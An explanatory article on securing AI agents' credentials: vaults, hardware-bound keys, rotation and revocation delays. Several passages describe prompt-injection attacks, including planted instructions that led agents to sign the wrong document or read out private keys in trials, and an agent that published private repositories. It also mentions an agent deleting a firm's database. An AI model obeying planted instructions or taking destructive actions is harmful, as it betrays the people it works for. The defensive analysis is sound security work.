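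In September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a product of this kind made by their employer, Corvic, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The agent's code named a connection, such as GitHub, and Corvic's vault added the credential outside the code's reach. A call to GitHub succeeded, although the researchers found no credential in the program's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the request as the program prepared it. They also called three services that send back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

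The maker ran this small test, which didn't use a standard set of prompt-injection attacks or try to make the vault follow a redirect to another address. The test found one fault, in which the vault put the key for an economic-data service in the wrong part of the request. The call failed, but nothing leaked.

Kenney and colleagues also scored several risks out of 25, before and after adding the vault. They judged that the risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while that from a connection with overly broad permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are opinions, not measurements, but the contrast is believable because a vault hides a key without changing what the key permits.

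It also puts many keys in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their applications. The company advised affected users to replace those secrets.

A proxy must also authenticate its callers, or anyone who can reach it can use its keys. MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, often act as proxies because they hold the credentials for the services behind them. *Agent Authenticator* cites a count by the security company Astrix in which 88% of 5,205 open-source MCP servers needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens. Prakash mentions a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them. The two samples are different, and both figures are second-hand. MCP now has a standard way for an agent to authenticate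 to a server, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reports that servers often relied on custom code to authenticate to the services behind them.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a wallet that, like a proxy, runs as a separate process from the agent. It holds the agent's private key and signs on the agent's behalf without ever releasing the key. The paper recommends that the wallet word every refusal identically, because an attacker could otherwise have a misled agent try one request after another and learn the wallet's rules from the replies.

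### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator*, published in November 2026 by the independent researcher Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, goes further and puts the private keys in hardware. It is modeled on the passkey, a login method in which a person's phone or computer holds a separate key for each website and the browser determines which site is asking. Passkeys require a human gesture for every login, so an agent can't use them on its own.

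In the proposed design, a background program outside the agent's control creates a separate key for each agent and service. The keys stay in a security chip such as a TPM, which many computers have. The program that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose it. If a planted instruction sends the agent to an imitation of the accounting service, there is no key for that address.

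A person approves each key in advance by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The authenticator checks each login against the mandate before signing. If the mandate marks an action as risky, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's phone and waits for approval. The service then uses DPoP to issue a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key.

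Nobody has built or tested the full design. The paper reports no measurements of speed, usability or security, and its security analysis is informal. It also describes five real incidents and predicts how the design would have changed them. In one from 2025, a malicious post in a public code repository led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. According to the paper, the mandate would have contained this by limiting the agent to named repositories. That seems right if the person who signed the mandate had kept the list short.

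One weakness is that most desktop operating systems can't reliably identify the program that asked the chip for a signature. The authenticator would have to check this in software, and an intruder with administrator rights could defeat the check. Another is that people may approve prompts on their phones without reading them.

Signing with hardware-held keys could also be too slow. Sambrook and Sovio, both at Huawei, built a system other than DPoP that uses such keys, and measured about 350 milliseconds per signature on one TPM, compared with about 10 on a software imitation. DPoP needs a new signature for every request, so at the TPM's speed an agent making 200 calls in a row would spend about 70 seconds waiting for signatures. Sambrook and Sovio designed their system for occasional, important signatures and exclude signing every call, though faster hardware may make that practical.

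### When the agent itself makes the request

An intruder who controls the agent's program can make any call the agent could, whichever type of credential the agent uses. The type of credential affects what the intruder can still use after the firm regains control.

| Credential | What an intruder can take away and use later |
|---|---|
| API key | The key, until someone cancels it |
| Signed access token | The token, until it expires |
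| Refresh token | A source of new access tokens, unless the issuer also requires something the intruder couldn't copy |
| Certificate or DPoP token, with its private key in a file | The private key and everything that depends on it |
| Certificate, with its private key in hardware | Nothing that opens a new connection |
| DPoP token, with its private key in hardware | Proofs signed in advance, until the access token expires or the gateway demands a fresh value |
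| Secret held by a proxy | Nothing, unless the proxy also accepts calls from elsewhere |

This is a good reason to prefer the last three, but they give much less protection when an agent has read a planted instruction, because the chip or proxy can't check whether the request is what the firm wanted.

Sambrook and Sovio gave agents built on three language models the task of signing a document, and planted instructions in the material the agents read. In 72 trials, the planted instruction was to sign a different document. The key was in a software imitation of a hardware key store, and the researchers had switched off all other checks. The attack succeeded 16 times, or 22%. In another 36 trials, the planted instruction was to read out the private key. This worked 8 times when the key was in an ordinary file and never when it was in the key store, because there was no file to read.

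The trials show that an attacker can get an agent to sign the wrong document even when its key can't be stolen, but the 22% isn't a good estimate of how often this would happen in practice. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, which makes attacks easier. Results also varied widely between models: Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 1 of 24. The researchers left a fourth model out of the totals because it resisted almost every attack.

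Their most reliable remedy doesn't depend on the model. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the operator registers a hash of the approved document, and the system refuses to sign any other. With this and their other protections, all 144 attacks failed, including those aimed at the key. They suggest doing the same for payments by fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

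That would only partly work for the billing agent. The firm can take a supplier's account number from its own records, so small print in an invoice that names a different account wouldn't redirect the payment. But the firm often won't know the amount until the agent has read the invoice. When the operator can't fix the content in advance, Sambrook and Sovio's system asks a person to approve each signature.

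## Replacing a key without stopping the agent

The firm will have to replace the billing agent's key at some point, even if it guards the key well. The key may leak, an employee who kept a copy may leave, or the firm's rules may set a maximum age for keys. Replacing the key carelessly will stop the agent, just as cancelling it would.

Rotation replaces an identity's credential with a new one while the identity keeps its access. After a revocation, the agent may get no replacement. Expiry takes effect without anyone having to act, so a gateway that missed a revocation can accept the credential only until it expires.

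A rotation is complete only when the firm has revoked the old key. If the firm forgets this step, the agent has two working keys, and nothing will break to alert the firm. The firm can also let a credential expire before its replacement is in place. AWS warns that manually managed certificates cause outages this way, and recommends automatic renewal and a quarterly review of the whole inventory.

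### Two valid keys at once

The usual method needs an issuer that lets one identity have two valid keys for a while, as AWS does. In this section, key A is the billing agent's old key and key B is its new one.

1. The firm creates B under the agent's existing identity, with the same permissions as A. Both keys now work, and the agent still uses A.
2. It delivers B to every place where a copy of the agent reads its key. A program that reads its key only at start-up also needs a restart, ideally between invoices.
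3. It checks the use records to confirm that A is idle. Successful calls aren't enough evidence, because calls succeed with either key. The records have to show which key each call used.
4. It disables A. The gateway now refuses A, but the issuer keeps it on file and can switch it back on.
5. After a further wait, it deletes A for good.

Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less*, a checklist item for AWS accounts, gives the steps in the same order. In a longer version, Tenable advises against deleting the old key immediately, even when the records show no use. A program that seldom runs may not appear in those records. Cloudaware suggests waiting several days before checking the old key again, which would be too short to catch a copy of the billing agent that runs only at month-end.

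When that copy fails, the firm can switch key A back on, move the copy to key B, and disable A again. If the firm had already deleted A, the copy would stay down until somebody worked out where it reads its key. AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* recommends deleting a deactivated key once nobody needs it. This is worth doing because anyone with the right permission, which could include an intruder, can reactivate a disabled key.

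Many services make this harder than necessary. Lane (2026), in *Key And Token Rotation Needs An API In An Agentic Age*, observes that rotating a key has mostly meant a person logging into a dashboard, clicking "regenerate" and copying the new value by hand. If the button cancels the old key as it creates the new one, the agent fails until someone pastes in the new key.

### Cloudflare deletes a key that is still in use

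In *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, Jones describes a key rotation in which engineers did not check the use records. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, runs a storage service called R2, whose front end uses a key to authenticate to the storage machines. At 19:49 UTC the engineers created a new key. At 20:19 they installed it but left one parameter out of their commands, so the key went to a development version of the front end. The live version was still using the old key when the engineers deleted that key at 20:37.

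Nothing seemed wrong for an hour, because the deletion took time to spread through the storage machines. From 21:38 to 22:45, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed. The engineers suspected the new key wasn't spreading properly, so they created another and installed it with the same incomplete commands. They found the mistake at 22:36 in the release history of the live front end.

If the logs had recorded which key each call used, the engineers could easily have seen that the old key was still in use. Cloudflare now logs the last characters of the key's identifier, and staff must match them to the new key before deleting the old one. If the engineers had disabled the old key instead of deleting it, they could also have reactivated it, though reactivation might have taken as long to spread as the deletion did. That delay is also a reason not to delete a disabled key after only one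 hour without problems.

### When the key has already leaked

The overlap keeps the agent running, but it also keeps the old key working for anyone with a copy. In a planned rotation, the firm has no particular reason to think a thief has one. After the 10:00 leak, it does have a reason, so it should disable key A at once, let the billing agent stop, and only then create and deliver key B. Keeping A active to avoid the interruption makes sense only if a thief could do very little with it.

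Cloudflare followed this order in a separate incident, after attackers compromised Drift, an outside product connected to its systems. It first disabled the Drift connection to cut off the attackers, then issued new secrets for all services and began to rotate them weekly.

The agent's downtime depends largely on whether the firm knows every place its key is stored. *Why Is Credential Rotation So Hard?* (McDaniel, 2026) describes a leaked production key with copies in code, a configuration file, a build pipeline, a vault and a Jira ticket. Replacing it by hand takes three teams three days, but with a full inventory it takes only hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such copies, so these times are better read as an illustration than a measurement.

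*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a standard under which every leaked key would be revoked, or in the process of being revoked, within sixty seconds of being found. A firm that needs three days to deliver the replacement would be without its agent for those three days. Revoking the key immediately would still often be the right choice, but the firm should know in advance that it is accepting the outage.

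A thief who has several credentials is harder to shut out, because one may give access to the replacements for the others. This probably happened with Trivy, a free security scanner that many firms run automatically when they build software. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and rotated its credentials, but some of the old ones stayed valid.

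OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, adds that the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time and that the rotation took a few days. According to the entry, the attacker may have used a still-valid token during those days to read the new secrets, though Aqua's account mentions only the surviving credentials. On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related tool to code that steals credentials. The team contained this in about three hours. On 22 March the attacker published more malicious versions, and Aqua Security concluded that the attacker had regained access.

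The firm with three agents could make the same mistake if a thief has the login to the vault that stores all three agents' keys. If the firm replaces the keys before revoking that login, the thief can read the new ones. The firm has to revoke the login first and then replace everything the login could reach.

### Ninety days and fifteen minutes

Scheduled rotation mainly protects against leaks that nobody notices. Suppose a key is valid for a time *L* and leaks at a uniformly random moment in that period. The thief can then use it for *L*/2 on average and *L* at worst. *L* includes any overlap during which the old key still works alongside the new one.

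| Life of the key | Thief's average time | Thief's longest time | Chance that the thief has at least an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 99.95% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 99.4% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 95.8% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 0% |

AWS recommends replacing its long-lived keys at least every 90 days. Using 15-minute tokens instead would cut the time a thief has to use a stolen credential by a factor of 8,640. Weekly or daily rotation would also cut it a lot, but nearly every thief would still have at least an hour, which is plenty for an automated attack. Even 15 minutes isn't safe, because the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only nine seconds.

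A key may leak when it is delivered rather than at a random moment, for example because someone pastes it into a chat message. The thief then has almost the whole of *L* to use it. Rotating keys by hand more often also means more of these deliveries.

If the firm discovers every leak and cancels the key a time *D* afterwards, where *D* is shorter than *L*, the thief can use the key for an average of *D* − *D*²/(2*L*). With *D* at one day, the average is 23.9 hours for a 90-day key and 23.6 hours for a 30-day key, so such a firm gains very little by rotating three times as often.

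Rotation matters more when detection is slow, but rotating every 90 days is too infrequent to help much even then. In the METR incident, thieves used a leaked key for three weeks. If a 90-day key leaks at a random moment, the thief has at least three weeks before it expires in 77% of cases.

### Refresh tokens that change at every use

When an issuer protects a refresh token by replacing it at every use, the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force) calls this refresh-token rotation. It can reveal a theft that nobody has noticed:

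1. The billing agent has refresh token R1, and a thief copies it.
2. The thief sends R1 to the issuer and receives an access token and a new refresh token, R2. The issuer marks R1 as used and records that R2 replaced it.
3. The real agent's access token runs out, so the agent sends R1 too.
4. The issuer's records show that somebody has already used R1. Two parties seem to have it, but the issuer can't tell which of them is the thief.
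5. The issuer revokes R2. The thief can't get any more access tokens, but neither can the agent until someone authorises it again.

If the agent refreshes first and the thief then sends the used token, the agent loses R2, its working refresh token. In both cases, access tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

The theft is detected only if both the thief and the agent use the token. If the firm switched the billing agent off last month without revoking its refresh token, a thief who finds the token can exchange it for a new one, and so on indefinitely. Detection also happens only at the next refresh. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, refreshes its login when the last refresh is more than about eight days old, or when a service rejects a call. A thief who refreshed a stolen Codex login might therefore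 go undetected for about a week.

Two legitimate copies of an agent can trigger the same alarm. Suppose two of the month-end copies start with R1. One refreshes and receives R2, and a minute later the other sends R1. The issuer can't distinguish this from theft, so it revokes R2 and both copies stop.

SAM's *The Rotating Token Race*, a journal written by a bot that manages coding agents, describes a variant of this. Two Codex sessions shared a login, and a coordinating program between them and OpenAI refreshed the tokens. When one session sent a token that the other had used 60 seconds earlier, the coordinator treated it as possibly stolen and returned an access token without a refresh token. Codex couldn't work without a refresh token, so it crashed.

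The fix was a five-minute grace period, during which the coordinator stores a hash of the replaced token and still gives the current tokens to a session that presents the old one. According to SAM, this gives a thief five extra minutes of access but no new refresh token. That seems to understate the risk, because the published code returns the current refresh token during those five minutes. A thief who can reach the coordinator with the old token in that time could therefore keep access after the grace period ends.

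Codex itself has a less risky remedy for copies that share a disk. In *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex code, Eric Traut describes how a session first checks whether another session has already updated the stored login and, if so, uses the updated version. Users still kept reporting errors about refresh tokens that had already been used, and a further change fixes two remaining gaps.

The simplest solution is to give each running copy of the agent its own login. OpenAI tells users not to share one login file between machines or simultaneous jobs. Restoring an old login file from a backup can cause the same failure, because it contains a used token. Refresh tokens tied to a private key avoid these false alarms, since the issuer doesn't have to replace them at every use.

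### What renews a short-lived credential

*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), published by the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, comes close to arguing that nobody would need to rotate credentials if they all expired within minutes. It proposes that a broker issue each agent a token for a single task, tied to the agent's private key and valid for five minutes by default. An agent that needs longer can renew the token, but only with the same or narrower permissions and only up to a limit. With a limit of twelve renewals, for example, a token could last at most 65 minutes.

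This removes the chore of replacing the token, because the agent renews it as part of its normal work. But the broker has to verify that a renewal request comes from the billing agent, so the agent must present a credential that outlives the token, such as a refresh token, a private key, or an identity from the platform that runs the agent. A thief who copies that credential can keep renewing, so the relevant *L* is the life of the longest-lived credential the thief can copy.

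A person still has to replace some of these longer-lived credentials. OpenAI's *Access tokens* describes tokens that let Codex run without a browser login, and tells users to keep them in a secret manager and rotate them regularly.

The issuer's signing key also needs rotation, again with an overlap. The issuer gives the gateways its new public key, starts signing with the new private key, and leaves the old public key in place until the last token signed with the old key has expired. With 15-minute tokens, the issuer can remove the old public key as soon as 15 minutes after the switch. If someone steals the signing key, the issuer has to withdraw the old public key at once, which stops every agent that still has an old token.

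Short-lived credentials also make agents depend on the issuer all day. With 15-minute tokens, each agent needs at least 96 a day. If agents renew five minutes before expiry, an issuer outage longer than five minutes will begin to interrupt their work, whereas an agent with a 90-day certificate could keep running.

Artis supports the proposal with a striking number. Suppose 100 agents do two-minute tasks with 15-minute tokens, "across 1,000 daily cycles". Each token stays valid for 13 minutes after its task ends, and Artis calculates 21,666 agent-hours a day in which a stolen credential would work for a task already finished. The multiplication is right if each agent does 1,000 tasks a day:

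100 × 1,000 × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes ≈ 21,667 hours

But a day has 1,440 minutes, so an agent that does two-minute tasks one after another can complete at most 720 a day. That gives 100 × 720 × 13 minutes, or 15,600 hours. If the 1,000 cycles are the total for all 100 agents, the answer is about 217 hours.

The unit is also misleading, and "token-hours" would be a better name than "agent-hours", because the sum counts each leftover token separately. At 720 tasks a day, each agent would have an average of 6.5 leftover tokens at any moment, so the sum exceeds the 2,400 agent-hours that 100 agents have in a day. The figure assumes that agents request a new token for every task. If they used each token until it expired, a busy agent would have almost no leftover tokens, but each token would need permissions for several tasks.

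These totals support a more modest version of the argument, that a token for a two-minute task shouldn't last 15 minutes, but they don't measure thefts. Five-minute tokens alone would cut the 15,600 hours to 3,600. Artis, who wrote the design being promoted, expects nearly zero hours if tokens also end when the task does, but something would then have to cancel each one.

### Thieves who get the new key too

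Rotation works against a thief who has only a copy of the key. If the intruder is still on the billing agent's machine, or can still read the vault, they will get B when the agent does. Shorter token lifetimes don't help, because the intruder can read each new token as it arrives. The firm has to remove the intruder or move the agent to a clean machine before it issues B. Keeping the private key in hardware would only prevent the intruder from using it on other machines.

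A thief can also keep access after a rotation if the agent is allowed to create its own keys. AWS's *How IAM users can manage their own access keys* covers accounts with this permission, which is convenient for automation because an agent could replace its own key on schedule. But a thief who has key A could use it to create another key, C, under the same identity. C would still let the thief in after the firm had replaced A with B, confirmed that A was idle and deleted it.

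The remedy is to reserve the right to create keys for a separate rotation program that the billing agent can't control. After a leak, the firm should list every key under the agent's identity, not only the one that leaked, or suspend the identity while it checks. Refresh-token rotation is safer in this respect because the agent has to use up its old token to get a new one, so it can't accumulate spares.

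### Why passwords are different

NIST's digital identity guidelines tell services to make people change their passwords only when there is evidence of a compromise, not on a schedule. The main reason for this advice doesn't apply to the 90-day rule for keys. People respond to forced changes by choosing weaker passwords or making small, predictable edits, so a thief with an old password can often guess the current one. When an issuer generates a random 128-bit key, the new key has no relation to the old one, and nobody has to remember it.

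The problem of inconvenience still applies, though. If rotation takes an afternoon and sometimes causes an outage, staff will keep spare copies of keys or ask for exemptions. It's hard to say whether a 90-day schedule prevents more trouble than it causes for a key that people replace by hand and keep in one well-guarded place, because each change is a chance to repeat Cloudflare's mistake or leave the new key in a chat message.

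Automatic rotation avoids most of that burden. It also gives the firm regular practice, which may be more useful than the key's shorter life. A firm that replaces the billing key every week knows where all the copies are and how long the change takes, so it doesn't have to find out during a leak.

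## How a revocation reaches the places that enforce it, and how long it takes

When the firm revokes a key, the issuer can update its own record almost at once, but a gateway that hasn't received the update will keep accepting the key.

The revocation window is the time between a revocation order and the last call accepted with the revoked credential. It doesn't include the time the firm takes to notice a leak. Suppose the billing agent's key leaks at 10:00, the firm orders its revocation at 11:00, and a gateway accepts the thief's last call at 11:04. The window is four minutes, although the thief had access for 64 minutes.

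A caller making *r* calls a second can make up to *r* × *W* calls in the *W* seconds before a revocation takes effect. At three calls a second, a modest rate for a program, a gateway that caches the issuer's last response for 60 seconds can accept up to 180 more calls. A gateway that checks only the signature and expiry time of a 15-minute token can accept up to 2,700. Even 180 could be far too many, since PocketOS lost its database to a single call.

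### What a successful reply from the issuer means

RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), defines a standard way to cancel OAuth tokens. The agent's program sends the token to the issuer, along with the program's own login credential if it has one. The issuer checks that the token belongs to that program, cancels it and returns a success code.

Lodderstedt and colleagues write in the standard that a cancellation takes effect immediately, but that in practice it may reach some servers before others. They ask implementers to keep that delay short but set no limit. They require issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. An issuer can therefore follow the standard and still leave a thief with a working access token until it expires.

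A success code doesn't prove that a token was revoked, because the issuer returns the same code for a token that was never valid. A script that sends a truncated token by mistake therefore gets a success code even though it revoked nothing. If the issuer returns a "temporarily unavailable" error, the script has to assume that the token still works and try again.

The procedure is mainly for tidying up, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and isn't generally meant as a defence against theft. The request needs the agent's login credential, which a security team trying to cut off the billing agent may not have. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft from February, would let a security tool ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens. The issuer must cancel the refresh tokens, but cancelling access tokens is again optional. The success code means only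 that the process has begun, and the issuer can choose whether to send a second message when it has finished.

Honea's proposed sixty-second limit for revoking leaked keys leaves a similar gap, because a revocation that starts within a minute but takes fifteen minutes to reach the last gateway would seem to meet it.

### Asking the issuer about every call

The most direct solution is for the gateway to ask the issuer whether each token is still valid. The standard method is RFC 7662, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). The gateway authenticates itself to the issuer and sends the token it received. The issuer checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, and verifies its signature if it has one. It replies with "active": true or "active": false, and can add details such as the token's permissions and expiry time. It shouldn't give a reason when a token is inactive, so the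 gateway can't tell a revoked token from an expired one.

If the gateway checks with the issuer on every call, a revoked token keeps working only until the issuer has updated its own servers. Each check adds a network trip, and an agent making three calls a second all day would cause 259,200 lookups. Subramanian and Sengupta think the added delay is usually acceptable, because tokens that a service checks entirely offline are extremely hard or even impossible to revoke.

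Caching reduces the load. If the gateway stores each answer for 60 seconds, the same agent causes 1,440 lookups a day at each gateway it uses. In the worst case, the token is revoked just after the gateway stores a positive answer, and the agent can still make the 180 calls above. A revocation at a random moment allows about 90 on average. Richer lets the system's designers decide how long to cache answers, but a gateway may not keep one beyond the token's own expiry. Highly sensitive services can do without a cache. The billing firm could use cached answers for reading invoices and make a fresh check before every payment.

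### Lists, and waiting for expiry

With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the status of many tokens, and each gateway downloads the list at intervals. The gateway can then check any token without a network request. In one common design, each token has a numbered position in a long string of bits, and the issuer changes the bit at that position to revoke the token. A list for a million tokens needs a million bits, or 125 kilobytes before compression.

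A revoked token keeps working until the issuer publishes a new revocation list and the gateway downloads it. If the gateway downloads a list every five minutes, a thief making three calls a second can get 900 through between downloads. This limit only holds if the gateway stops relying on a list once it is too old. Otherwise, someone who blocks the download can keep a revoked token working until it expires.

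The issuer can also stop renewing the billing agent's tokens and wait for the last one to expire, which requires no messages to the gateways. With a 15-minute token, the agent can make up to 2,700 calls after the revocation, as already mentioned, and an average of 1,350 if the revocation comes at a random moment. With a one-hour token, it can make up to 10,800. This method is simple and hard to break, but the firm can't speed it up in an emergency.

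### Pushed security events

The issuer can notify gateways of a revocation instead of waiting for them to check. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending signed security messages between organisations' systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines several of the messages. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page lists both as final specifications.

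For the billing agent, a revocation would work like this:

1. The gateway's operator sets up a stream of events from the issuer in advance and chooses how to receive them. With push, the issuer sends each event as it happens. With poll, the receiving program collects waiting events at intervals.
2. The firm cancels the agent's session, and the issuer signs a "session-revoked" event that identifies the session or the agent. It can include the time of the revocation and a reason.
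3. A receiver, which may be the gateway itself or a program that serves several gateways, verifies the signature and acknowledges the event.
4. The gateways refuse further calls under that session.

The event definitions in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) set no deadline for delivering an event or acting on it. In the first sample event, the issuer creates the message 168 seconds after the revocation. The numbers are only illustrative, but an agent making three calls a second could make 504 calls in that time, before the issuer had sent anything.

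CAEP is broad enough to cover agents, since it mentions "robotic users", but most of the details concern people. A "credential-change" event has standard labels for passwords, PINs, certificates and several kinds of login device, but not for API keys, so the sender and receiver would have to agree on a label for them. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July draft of minimum requirements, requires that a receiver be able to request a test event to check that the stream still works. Without a test event, a receiver that gets no events can't tell whether the stream is broken or there is nothing to report.

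Microsoft runs the largest deployment described here, in its login service Entra ID, and made it generally available in January 2022. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes it as allowing immediate revocation even when the token is formally valid. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, however, gives near real time as the goal and states that customers may see delays of up to 15 minutes while an event spreads. In the worst case, revocation is therefore no faster than letting a 15-minute token expire.

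Microsoft also extends the lifetime of tokens in these sessions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that tokens can last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, because events now trigger revocation. Applications are more stable because they renew their tokens less often. But if an event never arrives and nothing else stops the token, a caller making three calls a second could make 302,400 calls in 28 hours.

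A firm worried about lost revocation events would do better to use short-lived tokens as well as events. If an event arrives after five seconds, the thief gets at most 15 more calls, and if it is lost, the 15-minute expiry still limits the thief to 2,700.

### Credentials that lapse without a heartbeat

All the methods so far except expiry need a message to reach the gateway. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) reverses this by making the credential work only while messages keep arriving. The main concern is an agent that starts many sub-agents. In Deochake's example, a coding agent starts 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens and begins to produce faulty patches. The operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents can continue to change and deploy code until their tokens expire.

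Under the proposed scheme, the parent agent signs a short message called a heartbeat every few seconds and sends it to its sub-agents. When a sub-agent calls a service, the gateway sends it a random value, which the sub-agent signs together with the latest heartbeat. The gateway verifies both signatures, confirms that the sub-agent belongs to that parent, and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. It needs only the parent's public key, which it stored earlier, so it doesn't have to contact anyone.

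When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the sub-agents' credentials soon become useless. The revocation window *W* satisfies

*W* ≤ *W*max + Δ*h* + ε

where *W*max is the greatest age the gateway accepts, Δ*h* is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the allowance for clock error. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and gives 40 seconds as the resulting worst case, or 120 calls at three a second.

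Deochake, of the security company SentinelOne, reports that heartbeats make a revocation take effect 90 times faster than with OAuth. That figure is an hour divided by 40 seconds, so it assumes OAuth tokens that last an hour and can't be cancelled early. Compared with a gateway that caches the issuer's answers for 60 seconds, heartbeats would be 1.5 times faster. Their main advantage is that they still work when the gateway has lost its connection to the issuer. In a test with 49 agents arranged in four levels, all of them lost access within the predicted time.

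A thief who copies the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. To stop this, the firm must contact every gateway to withdraw the public key, which the scheme was meant to avoid. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is in secure hardware. The parent also has to stay connected. If it loses contact with its sub-agents for long enough, gateways will refuse them as if the firm had revoked them. Deochake suggests grace periods to prevent this, but they extend a revoked agent's access by the same amount.

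| Method | What limits the window | Most calls accepted after revocation, at three a second |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the issuer every time | The issuer's own internal delay | Close to none, if the issuer updates at once |
| Asking, with a 60-second cache | The life of a stored answer | 180 |
| List downloaded every five minutes | The interval between downloads | 900 |
| Waiting for a 15-minute token to expire | The token's remaining life | 2,700 |
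| Pushed events | Delivery time, or expiry if the event gets lost | 2,700 at Microsoft's 15 minutes |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | The greatest age accepted, plus the interval | 120 |

The cache and list figures assume that the issuer updates its own records immediately. All of them also assume one caller working at a steady rate, so a thief with several machines could do more.

### When the gateway can't reach the issuer

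A gateway that checks every call with the issuer needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't respond. It can fail open (allow the call) or fail closed (refuse it). RFC 7662 doesn't specify which.

The argument for failing open is that revocations are rare and most callers are legitimate. Suppose the issuer is unreachable 0.1% of the time, about nine hours a year, and revocations happen independently of these outages. Then only one revocation in a thousand would begin during an outage. Failing closed would stop all three of the firm's agents for those nine hours to guard against a revocation that probably won't happen during them.

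Failing open is riskier if an attacker can cause the outage. A thief who can flood the issuer or block the gateway's connection to it can keep a revoked key working for as long as the attack lasts, and has good reason to do so just after the firm revokes the key. Failing closed removes that incentive, but it lets anyone who only wants to do damage stop the agents with the same attack.

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (October 2026), Liu, Yu and Zhang compared ten simplified models of revocation methods on 1,000 simulated gateways. When they interfered with 20% of the paths, availability for legitimate callers fell by 20% in the model that failed closed. They don't recommend one rule for every case, but suggest that high-impact work might pause or go through a direct check until the gateways have confirmed a revocation.

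It makes sense to decide separately for each action what happens when contact with the issuer is lost. The billing agent could keep reading invoices on the issuer's last answer for, say, five minutes, while the gateway refuses all payments until it can check again. With a 60-second cache, that grace period would let a revoked agent keep reading for up to six minutes, or 1,080 calls. An unlimited grace period would be the same as failing open.

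### Deleted Google keys

If an issuer runs thousands of servers, a deleted key can keep working for a long time even when the issuer's gateways check the key on every call, because the deletion doesn't reach all the servers at once. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* reports how long this took at Google in tests that the security company Aikido published in May 2026.

In each of ten trials over two days, the researchers created a Google API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The last successful request came a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23 minutes. Ten trials are too few to establish a maximum, and Leon notes that sending requests faster might have revealed longer delays. Aikido sells security products, but anyone with a Google account could repeat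 the test.

The deleted keys worked for some requests and failed for others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In five further trials, the researchers sent requests from machines in three Google regions at once. The median success rate over the whole window was about 49% from the eastern United States and from western Europe, but 22% from South-East Asia. The researchers couldn't determine the reason from outside.

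This makes it hard for a firm to test whether its deletion has worked. If each request still has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that Google refuses all of 20 attempts with the deleted key is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The firm would need 90 attempts to bring that below 1%. Requests from one machine may also keep reaching the same servers, in which case even 90 refusals would be weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

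The delay depended on the type of credential. Keys for Google Maps and Google's BigQuery database had delays similar to those of keys for its Gemini models. But a newer type of Gemini key stopped working about one minute after deletion, and keys for service accounts, which Google provides for programs, stopped working after about five seconds. Google could therefore revoke some credentials quickly across its network, which weakens the excuse that its size makes long delays unavoidable.

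When the researchers deleted a key, Google's page displayed the message that "it can no longer be used to make API requests". They reported the delay, and Google closed the report as "won't fix". Leon understands Google's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security problem. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* covers the findings but includes no statement from Google, so that explanation comes only from Aikido.

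At the time, Aikido advised treating the deletion of such a key as taking 30 minutes and watching the key's traffic throughout, though Google's console puts refused calls from all deleted keys under one label. A firm should probably choose a type of credential that can be revoked faster if it can. Even a short delay can be serious if the key has powerful permissions. Leon mentions earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys kept working for about four seconds, long enough for an attacker to use one to create new credentials.

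### Received and stored, but not enforced

Google's servers did eventually refuse the deleted keys. A revocation can also stop partway and stay there while every report the firm receives looks normal. Liu and colleagues divide its path into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
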